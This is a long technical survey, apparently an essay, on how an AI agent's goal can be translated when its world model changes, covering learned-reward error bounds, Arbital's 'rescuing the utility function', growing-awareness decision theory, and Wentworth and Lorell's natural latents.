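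If the translation is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the loss from a single choice is at most 2ε, because the agent can overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best state by ε. Limiting only the average error, to δ, gives a much weaker guarantee. If the rarest state makes up a share *m* of the test cases, the error on that state could be as large as δ/*m*, and the loss from a single choice is also at most δ/*m*. With 1,000 equally common states and δ = 0.001, this allows a loss of 1, the whole range of the utility function. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be at most 0.0001, or at most 0.0000001 with a million states.

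Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove more general results for MDPs in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given distribution of test data, a low enough expected error in a learned reward function guarantees that a policy optimised for it incurs only a small loss. But for any fixed expected error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which the resulting policy can still be very bad. The expected error is therefore of little use unless we also know how thoroughly the data cover the states an optimised policy might visit.

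They find that similar problems persist when designers penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy, a common technique in training language models. The example with the fake suggests why. Designers often measure the departure by KL divergence. If the reference policy reaches each of the 1,000 states equally often, a policy that always goes to the fake has a divergence of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the reference policy reached the fake one time in a million, the divergence would be about 20 bits, so making this bad state a thousand times rarer only doubles the penalty for seeking it out.

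Learned mappings can fail in the same way. Van der Pol and colleagues train a network to map states into a simpler space, penalising it when acting and mapping fail to commute and when it predicts the wrong reward. When rewards are rare, the network can nearly avoid both penalties by mapping every state to the same point. Acting and mapping then commute perfectly, and if only one state in a thousand brings a reward, predicting no reward anywhere is wrong only 0.1% of the time. But all plans look equally good, so the mapping has not preserved the goal. To prevent this, van der Pol and colleagues add a penalty for placing randomly chosen other states too close to the predicted next state. This keeps states apart in general, but it does not specifically protect the distinctions that matter for the goal.

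*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) bounds an agent's error by the sum of two terms, divided by 1 − γ. The first term measures how far the agent is from solving the coarse problem, and the second measures the harm done by the mapping in the worst state. The paper proposes refining the mapping once the first term becomes smaller than the second. Its algorithm for building the mapping minimises an average over states and actions, because the worst-case measure often takes a lot of computation. It also derives conditions under which a low average can still limit the worst case.

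A compromise is to measure errors only in the states that matter for the choice. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the loss by adding up errors over the states visited by the best policy and by the policy that the coarse model recommends. Errors in other states do no harm. However, a designer cannot know which states the recommended policy will visit until the agent has optimised the translated goal.

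This is a reason to test a translated goal by optimising it again from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that earlier work mainly judged a learned reward function by the policy trained alongside it. A reward function can pass that test and still fail to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy may visit states that the original never reached, so a new optimiser is also more likely to find the fake in a translated goal. Designers should run this test in simulation, and they need a way to recognise the fake when the agent finds it.

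## What should happen when the new model draws distinctions the goal never settled?

The vault's owner always knew that a diamond was worth more than a fake, so a translation that lost the difference was wrong. Often, though, nobody has decided whether a distinction matters. A goal stated in a coarse model may not cover differences that only a finer model can describe, and in that case a better φ will not reveal how the goal applies to them.

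### Ten positions become a hundred

In 2013 one critic of de Blanc's formula *U*(φ(*s*)) gave this example. An agent lives on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. Position *x* has utility *x*, so the agent wants to reach the far end. It then discovers that there are really a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious mapping drops the last digit, so 47 becomes 4. Under this mapping, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, position 50 is worth 5, and an agent that has reached 90 gains nothing by continuing to 99.

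The critic thought this probably wasn't what the agent wanted. Whether the critic is right depends on something the old utility function doesn't record. Suppose the ten positions in the old model are rooms and the hundred in the new one are floor tiles. A runner who earns money for distance should carry on to tile 99. A night watchman who protects whichever room he is in, where later rooms hold more valuable stock, can stop just inside the last door. Both had the same utility function in the old model, so we can't use that model to distinguish them.

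The critic's repair starts with a *prior*, here a probability distribution over all utility functions on the new model. The agent adopts the most probable function whose average over each group of ten positions equals that group's old value. The critic's example of a smooth goal, *x*/10, doesn't quite meet this constraint. It gives positions 40 to 49 the values 4.0 to 4.9, which average 4.45 instead of 4. Every group's average is 0.45 too high, so the corrected function is *x*/10 − 0.45. The error is harmless because subtracting a constant from every outcome's utility does not change the ranking of plans.

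A more serious difficulty is that the constraint supplies only ten equations for a hundred unknown values, so it leaves most of the goal undetermined. The staircase satisfies it exactly, but so does a perverse goal that runs backwards within each group, ranking tile 90 above tile 99. The prior has to decide between such goals. The critic attributed this prior to the agent's "meta-preferences", conceding that this was only a name, and suggested that they might favour utility functions that are smooth, symmetric or simple to compute.

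Even smoothness, which sounds precise, has several meanings. Suppose each step costs the agent 0.06 and it starts somewhere in the middle. Three ways of measuring smoothness, all combined with the averaging constraint, give three different stopping points:

| What the prior keeps small | Resulting goal | Where the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the differences between neighbours | The staircase (tied for best) | 90 |
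| The sum of the squared differences | Almost a straight line, but flatter at both ends | 95 |
| The largest single difference | The straight line *x*/10 − 0.45 | 99 |

The staircase does well on the simple sum because it rises by 9 in total, while the straight line rises by 9.9. So a designer who asked for a smooth goal could get back the goal that prompted the complaint.

A prior that favours symmetric goals can do more damage. Suppose the vault's owner had only ever thought about "the stone in the vault", and the new model distinguishes a diamond from a glass copy that behaves the same way. The prior would give both stones the same value.

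One reply to the critic is that φ can return probabilities, which smooths the steps without any prior. If tile 47 maps to room 4 with probability ¾ and to room 5 with probability ¼, its utility is 4.25, as on the straight line. This works between the middle of the first room and the middle of the last, but not beyond. An average of old utilities can't exceed the highest of them, which is 9, so if the last ten tiles have to average 9, each must be worth exactly 9. Without the averaging constraint, a probabilistic φ could produce a goal that rises all the way, such as *x*/11, but no φ can make a new state better than the best state the agent already knew about. De Blanc's algorithm also chooses φ to match the two models' predictions, so it would smooth a goal only by accident.

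The critic also pointed out that a goal can fail to settle attitudes to risk. Designers might make a robot cautious about some resource, so that it prefers a guaranteed amount to an even chance of twice as much. If the robot later discovers a different resource, nothing makes it cautious about that one too, unless its designers gave it a suitable meta-preference or it learns that one resource can replace the other.

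### Rescuing the utility function

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X unless we have some reason not to.

The main example imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely feeling warm. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing particles that bounce around gives these people no warm feeling, and some of them conclude in despair that heat does not exist. The case against despair has roughly five premises:

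1. Human emotions attach automatically to an inborn picture of the world, in which warmth is not made of anything. It is no surprise that a picture of particles fails to trigger them.
2. Heat is the disordered motion of particles. This is a fact about physics, and it leaves open how anyone should feel.
3. "There is really no such thing as heat" therefore contains a value judgement, that warmth matters only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe.
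4. Nobody could reasonably expect the lowest level of physics to match an inborn picture. Anyone who accepts that judgement was bound to be disappointed.
5. It is not sensible to end up as an agent whose utility function is zero everywhere.

The third premise seems right, and it is useful well beyond this example. If an agent assigns zero value to every quantum universe, its programmers accidentally made that judgement for it; the agent did not discover that diamonds are worthless.

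Arbital acknowledges that the fifth premise is an appeal to intuition. It compares three agents: one that is confused about warmth and wants to resolve the confusion, one that has erased all its feelings about warmth and doesn't miss them, and one that values particle motion just as people used to value warmth. The second and third are coherent, and neither wants to become the other, so a confused agent that wants only to be coherent has no reason to prefer either outcome. People find the argument convincing because they still have the old feelings and can notice what they would lose.

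This limits how far the argument applies to a machine. The classical-atom diamond maximiser in effect values only diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, so it is not confused, and advice about quarks would not help it. Its designers would have to build in the default before the discovery that carbon atoms are not fundamental.

They would also have to decide how far back the rescue should go. Suppose the warmth-lovers had first believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had built a moral theory around it. When the theory fails, they could look for the nearest thing to caloric, which might be electricity. Arbital describes going back to the original feeling of warmth and finding out what it corresponds to as more appealing. People can do this because they still have the feeling, but an agent whose goal is just a utility function over quantities of caloric has nothing to go back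 to unless its designers also stored the examples or reasons that led them to write that function.

Going back is not always the better choice. Arbital describes Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. She could rebuild her views from her feelings about ownership and reward. But no factual mistake led to her belief in property, so she could just as well keep it and accept that she owns a changing collection of atoms. Arbital leaves open which moral theories a rescue should preserve. One suggested test is to ask what someone would have valued if she had always known the truth and nobody had told her to be upset about it. The test is easy to apply to heat, because almost everyone who grows up knowing about particles still likes a warm room.

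### Chillies, carbon-14 and chimpanzees

The default is clearest when X turns out to be one kind of thing. But suppose people had always valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chillies, then learned from physics that the two have little in common. We could decide that there are two kinds of valuable heat and value both as before, or the discovery might change how we feel about chillies. Arbital treats the first option as the default but does not rule out the second.

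Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but its nucleus has two extra neutrons. A diamond maximiser whose original model included only "carbon atoms" would have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, because "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" both describe nearly all the carbon atoms it has encountered.

Including carbon-14 also raises the question of whether the agent should maximise the number of atoms in diamonds or the weight of diamonds. In the old model every carbon atom weighed the same, so these were the same goal. But a carbon-14 atom weighs about a sixth more than a carbon-12 atom. An agent that counts atoms would be indifferent between the two, while one that measures weight might go to great lengths to add neutrons.

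The same structure appears in a question that people do care about, which is whether a chimpanzee is a person. According to Arbital, this is really a question about whether we should care a great deal about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, but minds have parts, and a chimpanzee has some of them. It can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone could know all these facts and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Any formula that automatically rewrote "person" in terms of brain regions would make that decision, perhaps without anyone noticing.

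For this reason Arbital suggests splitting the problem in two. The first part is to work out formally how an agent would translate "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. The second is to recognise borderline cases and ask the programmers about them, rather than optimise a weighted mixture of the possible meanings.

The chillies show why a mixture can go wrong. Suppose an agent thinks "heat" is equally likely to cover only fires or to cover fires and chillies equally. On average, it then values a fire at 1 and a chilli at ½. It will buy chillies whenever they cost less than half as much as fires, and could fill a freezing house with them. The agent was unsure what somebody meant, and asking would have resolved this. But a finer model may contain millions of new distinctions, and the programmers can't rule on them all. The agent should at least ask when different answers would lead it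 to different plans.

### Attaching value to events

The problem may start with the assumption that a utility function takes complete physical states as its input, which Abram Demski rejects in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On that assumption, if states are arrangements of quarks and a person values beauty, her utility function has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. Demski would start instead from what the agent can think about. Tables and quarks then have equal standing, because the agent infers both from its experience.

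The formal version, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, assigns utilities directly to *events*, such as "the room is warm". There need not be any complete description of the world underneath, since a new fact can always divide an event further. The values only have to be coherent. If an event *E* divides into *A* and *B*, then

*U*(*E*) = *P*(*A* | *E*) *U*(*A*) + *P*(*B* | *E*) *U*(*B*).

This solves part of the problem. If de Blanc's temperature-keeper had valued the event "this region is at 20°C", the discovery of quantum physics would not have changed that event or its value.

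The coherence condition does not settle how to value the parts. Suppose "there is heat in the house" has a utility of 1, and the new model divides it into fires and chillies with equal probability. The condition accepts 1 for each, but it also accepts 2 for fires and 0 for chillies, or the reverse. An agent choosing between buying firewood and buying chillies needs to know which values to use. On the line of a hundred positions, if the ten positions in each group are equally likely, the condition is identical to the critic's averaging constraint and leaves the same ninety values undetermined.

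A reviewer of Demski's post agreed that the problem was real but thought the framework offered "only some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how observations change their values. Demski hopes to use *logical induction*, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit with a series of bets. This is another coherence requirement, and the agent that erased its love of warmth could meet it as well as the agent that kept it.

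### Should the old averages survive?

Besides seeming too weak, the averaging constraint may be wrong. It assumes that an old event should keep its value when the agent learns to divide it, even though that value depends partly on the agent's beliefs. Decision theorists have studied whether probabilities should stay the same in such cases, under the name *growing awareness*.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) considers an agent that knows of certain actions and consequences. A state specifies which consequence each action would have, so two actions and two consequences make four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, the original four and five new ones. If it discovers a third action instead, there are eight, because each original state splits in two.

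They prove that, under certain consistency axioms, the old states (or the groups they split into) keep the ratios of their probabilities. For example, suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent gives the five new states a total of 0.2. The old states then have probabilities of 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. The theory does not determine the new states' total probability. One axiom also requires the agent to rank gambles over the old consequences as it did before, so its new utility function extends the old one.

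In this theory an agent can only add consequences to its list, so the theory doesn't fully provide what a designer would want after an ontological crisis. If "stone in the vault" turns out to cover both diamonds and fakes, an old consequence has split, and none of the theorems covers this case. The old utility function also gives no value for an entirely new consequence.

The rule about ratios also has counterexamples. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give some for both *refinement*, which divides old possibilities, and *expansion*, which adds possibilities outside them. In their example of refinement, you know that a cinema will show a thriller or a comedy tonight, in French or German. Then it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You consider the owner simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and since you associate easy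 language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely.

For example, suppose you first thought the two genres equally likely. You now give easy language a probability of 0.8, and a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.62. If you value thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0, the value of going to the cinema also rises from 0.5 to 0.62. Your tastes have not changed, but a rule that held the value at 0.5 would be a mistake because a thriller is now more likely.

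In one example of expansion, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party, which you had never considered. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their being just warm friends.

Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker rule, under which old probabilities must stay the same only on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so this assumption makes no difference and the cinema example is a counterexample to the weaker rule too. They leave open whether the weaker rule holds for expansions.

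A defender could say that such examples contain two events, a growth in awareness that preserves the ratios and then ordinary learning that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing triggers the second event. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to other counterexamples with a different division, in which the agent first revises what it is aware of and only then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. A similar division may help with goals, but it would still require working out how the old terms relate to the new possibilities, which is the same translation problem.

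The averaging constraint fails for the vault's owner in the same way. Suppose she has never heard of fakes. She assigns a utility of 1 to a stone in the vault and 0.6 to a sum of money, so she would not sell the stone for that sum. Then she learns that half of all such stones are glass. She would naturally value a diamond at 1 and a glass stone at 0. An untested stone is then worth 0.5, and she should take the money. But the averaging constraint would keep the untested stone at 1, so if glass is worth 0, a diamond would have to be worth 2. She was thinking of a diamond when she set the value at 1, so it makes more sense to keep that value for a diamond than for the average.

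### Newton's "mass"

Sometimes people had no single case in mind. The philosopher Hartry Field discusses an example from physics in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, but Einstein's special relativity has two candidates for it. *Rest mass* (also called proper mass) is the same for every observer. *Relativistic mass* equals the rest mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light, so it grows as the object moves faster.

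Newtonians believed that all observers would agree about an object's mass, which is true of rest mass, and that momentum was mass times velocity, which at high speeds is true only of relativistic mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field concluded that "mass", as Newtonians used it, did not determinately refer to either quantity but "partially referred" to both. This claim is narrower than W. V. Quine's thesis that translation in general is indeterminate.

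If Field is right, asking the programmer what she meant is not always enough. A Newtonian programmer who wrote "mass" into a utility function had no hidden opinion about which quantity she wanted. She would have to make a new decision, as people do about chimpanzees.

The indeterminacy rarely causes problems in practice. Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996) accepts that definitions of scientific terms are imprecise but argues that this does not normally make their reference unclear. Even where a term has two candidate referents, they may hardly differ. Rivadulla (2004) notes that physicists generally agree that relativity reduces to Newton's theory in a suitable limit, for example when *c* is treated as infinite. In that limit, rest mass and relativistic mass are equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 km per second, they differ by only five parts in a billion.

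An agent that maximises something may not stay at low speeds, where rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal. If it is told to make a stockpile's mass as large as possible, it could gather more material, or it could accelerate the existing material to 87% of the speed of light, which roughly doubles the relativistic mass and leaves the rest mass unchanged. The programmer needs to decide which kind of mass the goal refers to before the agent tries the second plan. Gathering material increases both kinds, so the agent can do that while it waits for her answer.

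## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

"Temperature" kept roughly the same meaning after the quantum revolution, but relativity left two candidate meanings for "mass". Someone who writes a goal today has to judge, before the new model exists, which of its terms will survive a change of model. Some theorems give conditions she can check in her own model. Others give conditions under which separate learners end up with nearly the same latent variables.

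### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, and want these to be a certain way, not just to look that way. Suppose an AI tries to learn what a woman wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention. She ranks these worlds low only when the pictures show mass graves, so the AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Observing her choices would not be enough either, because they reveal nothing about how much she values people she can never affect.

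The AI should therefore aim at the latent variable, not her estimate of it. But that variable is part of her model. If she values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do. It may predict badly if it adopts her model, but if it keeps its own, it may have nothing to put into her utility function. The *pointers problem* is to find what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to her latent variables, and to define "corresponds".

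Wentworth thinks at least some latent variables have counterparts in other models. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about other trees, and that pattern helps any agent make predictions.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice could be a person with a goal and Bob an AI system, or they could be one agent before and after a change of model. The theorem assumes two things about a pair of observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂:

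1. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
2. Each agent has a latent variable that *mediates* between the observables, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we fix the latent's value.

Agents that agree on every prediction can have very different latents, as Quine argued. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large neural network. *X*₁ is the first hundred numbers and *X*₂ the next hundred. The die's bias mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ because, once the bias is known, the first hundred rolls give no further information about the next hundred.

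Alice wants to know when Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine hers, whichever latent he uses. The answer depends on whether a latent is *redundant*, meaning that each observable alone determines it. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is roughly redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle shows it. A *natural latent* is one that both mediates and is redundant.

The main result is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. To see why, suppose that Bob's latent Λ mediates and Alice's latent Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Given any value of Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too. But they are also always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So Λ′ has a single possible value for each value of Λ, which makes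 Λ′ a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent therefore determines it. This is the kind of mapping that de Blanc's formula requires. If Λ′ = *g*(Λ) and Alice's goal is a utility function *U* over Λ′, then *U*(*g*(Λ)) expresses the same goal in Bob's model.

The converse is also true. Bob may use any latent that mediates, and *X*₁ itself does, because once we know *X*₁, *X*₂ can't tell us anything more about it. So if Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same argument, of *X*₂. That makes it redundant, and we already assumed that it mediates, so it is a natural latent.

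This converse is about worst cases. There may be no reason for a real network to use a raw sensor reading as its whole explanation of the world, so a translation can easily exist even when Alice has no guarantee of one.

Alice's latent also mediates, so it determines any redundant latent of Bob's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. But to translate her goal into Bob's model, Alice only needs her latent to be redundant and his to mediate.

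Few latents meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, which they measure in bits. Write *H*(*Y* | *X*) for the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after learning *X*. Let ε₁ be *H*(Λ′ | *X*₁) and ε₂ be *H*(Λ′ | *X*₂). Let ε₀ be the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still give about each other once we know Λ. Then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂.

Suppose we know Λ and then learn *X*₁. At most ε₁ of uncertainty about Λ′ remains, so the rest of *H*(Λ′ | Λ) is information that *X*₁ supplied. *X*₁ can supply at most ε₀ about *X*₂, and *X*₂ determines Λ′ to within ε₂, so *X*₁ can supply at most ε₀ + ε₂ about Λ′.

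### A coin and a gas

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority as the first.

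The exceptions occur when the bias is close to ½. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, and 6% of the possible biases are that close to ½. For those biases the majority is roughly a toss-up, with about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem's bound includes this error once for each batch, so it guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority with certainty, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits.

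The majority result does not mediate, because the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and about 2.9 remain once the majority in the first is known. If Alice instead records which of ten equal bands the frequency of heads falls into, only about 1.0 bit remains, but the redundancy error rises to 0.44 bits because a frequency near the edge of a band could fall on either side next time. So a coarse concept in a goal, such as "the coin favours heads", will translate more reliably than a finer one, such as "the bias is between 0.6 and 0.7".

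The gas example is less precise but closer to the original problem. It involves two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Measuring either region gives a very good estimate of the temperature. Chaotic motion wipes out almost everything else the regions might have had in common, so they are roughly independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

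This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature-keeper, which has to move from a classical model to a quantum one. However, the observables in this example are the detailed states of the two regions, which the two models describe in different terms. The agent would have to choose observables that both models predict, such as the readings of two thermometers. If the models agree about the readings, then any latent that explains why the thermometers match must contain the temperature, however the new model describes the underlying physics. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check whether their concepts are likely to survive in future theories.

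### Two sensors that agree 90% of the time

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables always agree about something and are otherwise independent. For example, if two strings of random bits have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, the shared half is an exact natural latent.

Suppose instead that a vault has two sensors. Each reports "diamond" half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. All four combinations of readings are possible, so the only quantity that each sensor determines with certainty on its own is a constant. A constant carries no information, so it would mediate between the sensors only if they were independent. They are not, so no exact natural latent exists.

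In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen give general formulas for the errors of two candidate latents, a constant and a copy of one observable. The table applies these formulas to the sensors and adds a third candidate, a hidden fact that each sensor reports wrongly 5.3% of the time.

| Latent | Information left unexplained | Uncertainty after reading sensor 1 | Uncertainty after reading sensor 2 |
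|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1's reading | 0 | 0 | 0.469 bits |
| The hidden fact | 0 | 0.298 bits | 0.298 bits |

Suppose Alice's latent is the hidden fact "the diamond is in the vault". Bob's latent is sensor 1's reading, and he treats sensor 2 as a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. They make identical predictions about the sensors, but Bob's latent doesn't determine Alice's. If he pursues her goal by making sensor 1 report "diamond", he will be wrong about the diamond 5.3% of the time even if he never tampers with anything.

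More sensors would help. If ten sensors with independent errors were split into two groups of five, either group alone would settle Alice's question to within 0.008 bits. Wentworth and Lorell similarly advise, when discussing dice, that combining many observables into two large groups is usually better than treating each one separately, because their error bound grows with the number of observables.

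The hidden fact in the table comes closer to meeting a weaker standard. A *stochastic* natural latent has to mediate between the observables, but neither observable has to determine it. Instead, once one observable is known, the other must add no information about the latent. By this standard the hidden fact's errors total 0.342 bits, compared with 0.469 for the best latent in the table under the original, *deterministic* standard. Stochastic natural latents are also easier to look for in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a researcher can search for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

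That post was supposed to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a few times larger. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours on the proof before they found a fatal flaw. They still believed the claim, because in extensive numerical searches the deterministic errors were never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic ones.

David Lorell proved it a year later, in *Redux* (August 2026), after about a month of work with large language models and the proof checker Lean. The first version allowed the errors to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Readers soon cut this to 96, proved that no factor below 1.948 would work, and extended the result to any number of observables. A factor of 96 is still too large for most practical purposes. For two yes-or-no observables, either a constant or a copy has an error of at most half a bit,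 so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic errors total less than about 0.005 bits.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem proves that a mapping exists but doesn't construct it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. An interpretability researcher who finds a pattern of activity in Bob's network that mediates between the first and second hundred numbers can use the theorem to conclude that the pattern encodes the die's bias. But the encoding can be arbitrarily complicated. If Bob stored an encrypted copy of *X*₁, his latent would determine Alice's perfectly, but she might never be able to decrypt it.

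Goals can also depend on variables that aren't redundant. If a glass copy fools all ten sensors in the same way, every group of sensors determines only whether a diamond or a convincing copy is in the vault. The guarantee then applies to that variable instead of the one the owner cares about. In the sealed box, no reading ever distinguishes the diamond from the fake, so there is no redundant information about the difference. Wentworth's original examples include the same difficulty, since people care whether a smiling person is really happy.

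Finally, the agents have to agree in their predictions, which an agent's old and new models often don't. They only need to agree about *X*₁ and *X*₂, so Alice and Bob can disagree about the rest of the world. The agreement can also be approximate. A lemma in the appendix of *Natural Latents* implies that if the KL divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's is ε, his latent still mediates under her predictions to within ε. The bound on the translation therefore grows by at most ε. A goal about temperature could survive a new theory that slightly corrects the thermometer readings, but not one that makes them unpredictable.

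*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) argues that work on natural latents relies on too few examples and ties them too loosely to the mathematics. This seems fair, since only the coin example in *Natural Latents* includes a calculation, and the coin's majority result is not itself a natural latent.

### Many concepts at once

A person's model contains many concepts of different scope, and a single latent between two observables can't represent how those concepts fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) addresses this. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics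 and population dynamics both need differential equations, that material should go in its own notebook with both tags, so that nobody has to fetch it twice.

In the formal version, the notebooks are latent variables and the answers are the variables to explain. The clerk must fetch at least as much information as the answers contain. A *perfect* condensation reaches this minimum for every possible set of questions. A concept is a latent together with all the more general latents above it. Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same variables contain the same concepts, and that each concept in one is a function of its counterpart in the other. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, where some information may leak into neighbouring concepts.

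Gillen and Daniel Chiang show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of condensation, with one notebook that has every tag. Condensation still depends on redundancy. In a perfect condensation, each variable alone must determine every latent that contributes to it. This is nearly true of clusters of points on a plane, because one point gives a fair idea of where the centre of its cluster is. Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories also start by assuming that the agents' models correspond on a few given variables.

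None of this shows that a given mind will use the concepts that translate well. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (November 2025), Wentworth asks why a water bottle seems like a more natural object than its left half, and gives three possible kinds of answer. An agent may prefer concepts that it can translate into other models (the subject of *Natural Latents*). The environment may favour certain concepts, as when all information about a gas is lost over time except a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Or training may give many different minds the same internal structure. Wentworth would like to show that all three lead to the same concepts, which would be strong evidence that those concepts are natural, but he describes this as an ideal for the research programme, not a result.

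One reader replied that being translatable is a much weaker property than being easy to understand. Tangled code and well-organised code can compute the same thing, but only the well-organised code is easy to reason about. For someone who wants to check an AI's goals, ease of understanding could matter more than whether a translation exists.

### Learners with the same objective

The natural latent theorem assumes almost nothing about how Bob learned his model, so it can't limit how complicated the mapping is. *Identifiability* theorems assume much more and guarantee a simple mapping. A latent variable is identifiable if every learner that does as well as possible on some objective recovers it, up to a simple transformation.

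Data alone are not enough. Suppose the world has two independent latent variables with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, so their values form a round cloud of points. Turning each point around the centre through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre twists the cloud but leaves its distribution unchanged. A learner that sees only separate snapshots therefore cannot tell which coordinates are the true ones.

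Researchers therefore assume further structure. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely on comparisons between diverse observations. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2025) relies on interactions within a concept differing in complexity from interactions between concepts.

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero use change over time. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) learns from pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video. Training pushes the network to give both observations similar codes (lists of numbers). LeJEPA also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the collapse to a single point that van der Pol and colleagues had to guard against.

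The theorem has three assumptions about the world:

1. The latent variables are independent of one another and change independently.
2. Their distribution is the same for both frames.
3. Each variable's next value is some function of its current value, plus independent noise.

It also assumes that the code has as many numbers as the world has latent variables. Klindt and colleagues prove that in worlds of this kind, LeJEPA is guaranteed to recover the latents linearly if and only if they are Gaussian. When they are Gaussian, every optimal code equals *Qz*, where *z* is the list of true latents and *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. They checked the proofs in Lean, taking some standard background results as given.

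The argument depends on how well different features of the world persist from one frame to the next. When the latents are Gaussian, we can split any number in the code into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If each latent has a correlation of ρ between frames, the linear part also has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Training rewards similar codes for successive frames, and any nonlinear part makes the codes less similar, so the best code is purely linear. With other distributions, the most persistent feature of a latent keeps the latent's values in order but stretches the scale unevenly. That would preserve a person's ranking of outcomes that are certain but could change their ranking of gambles.

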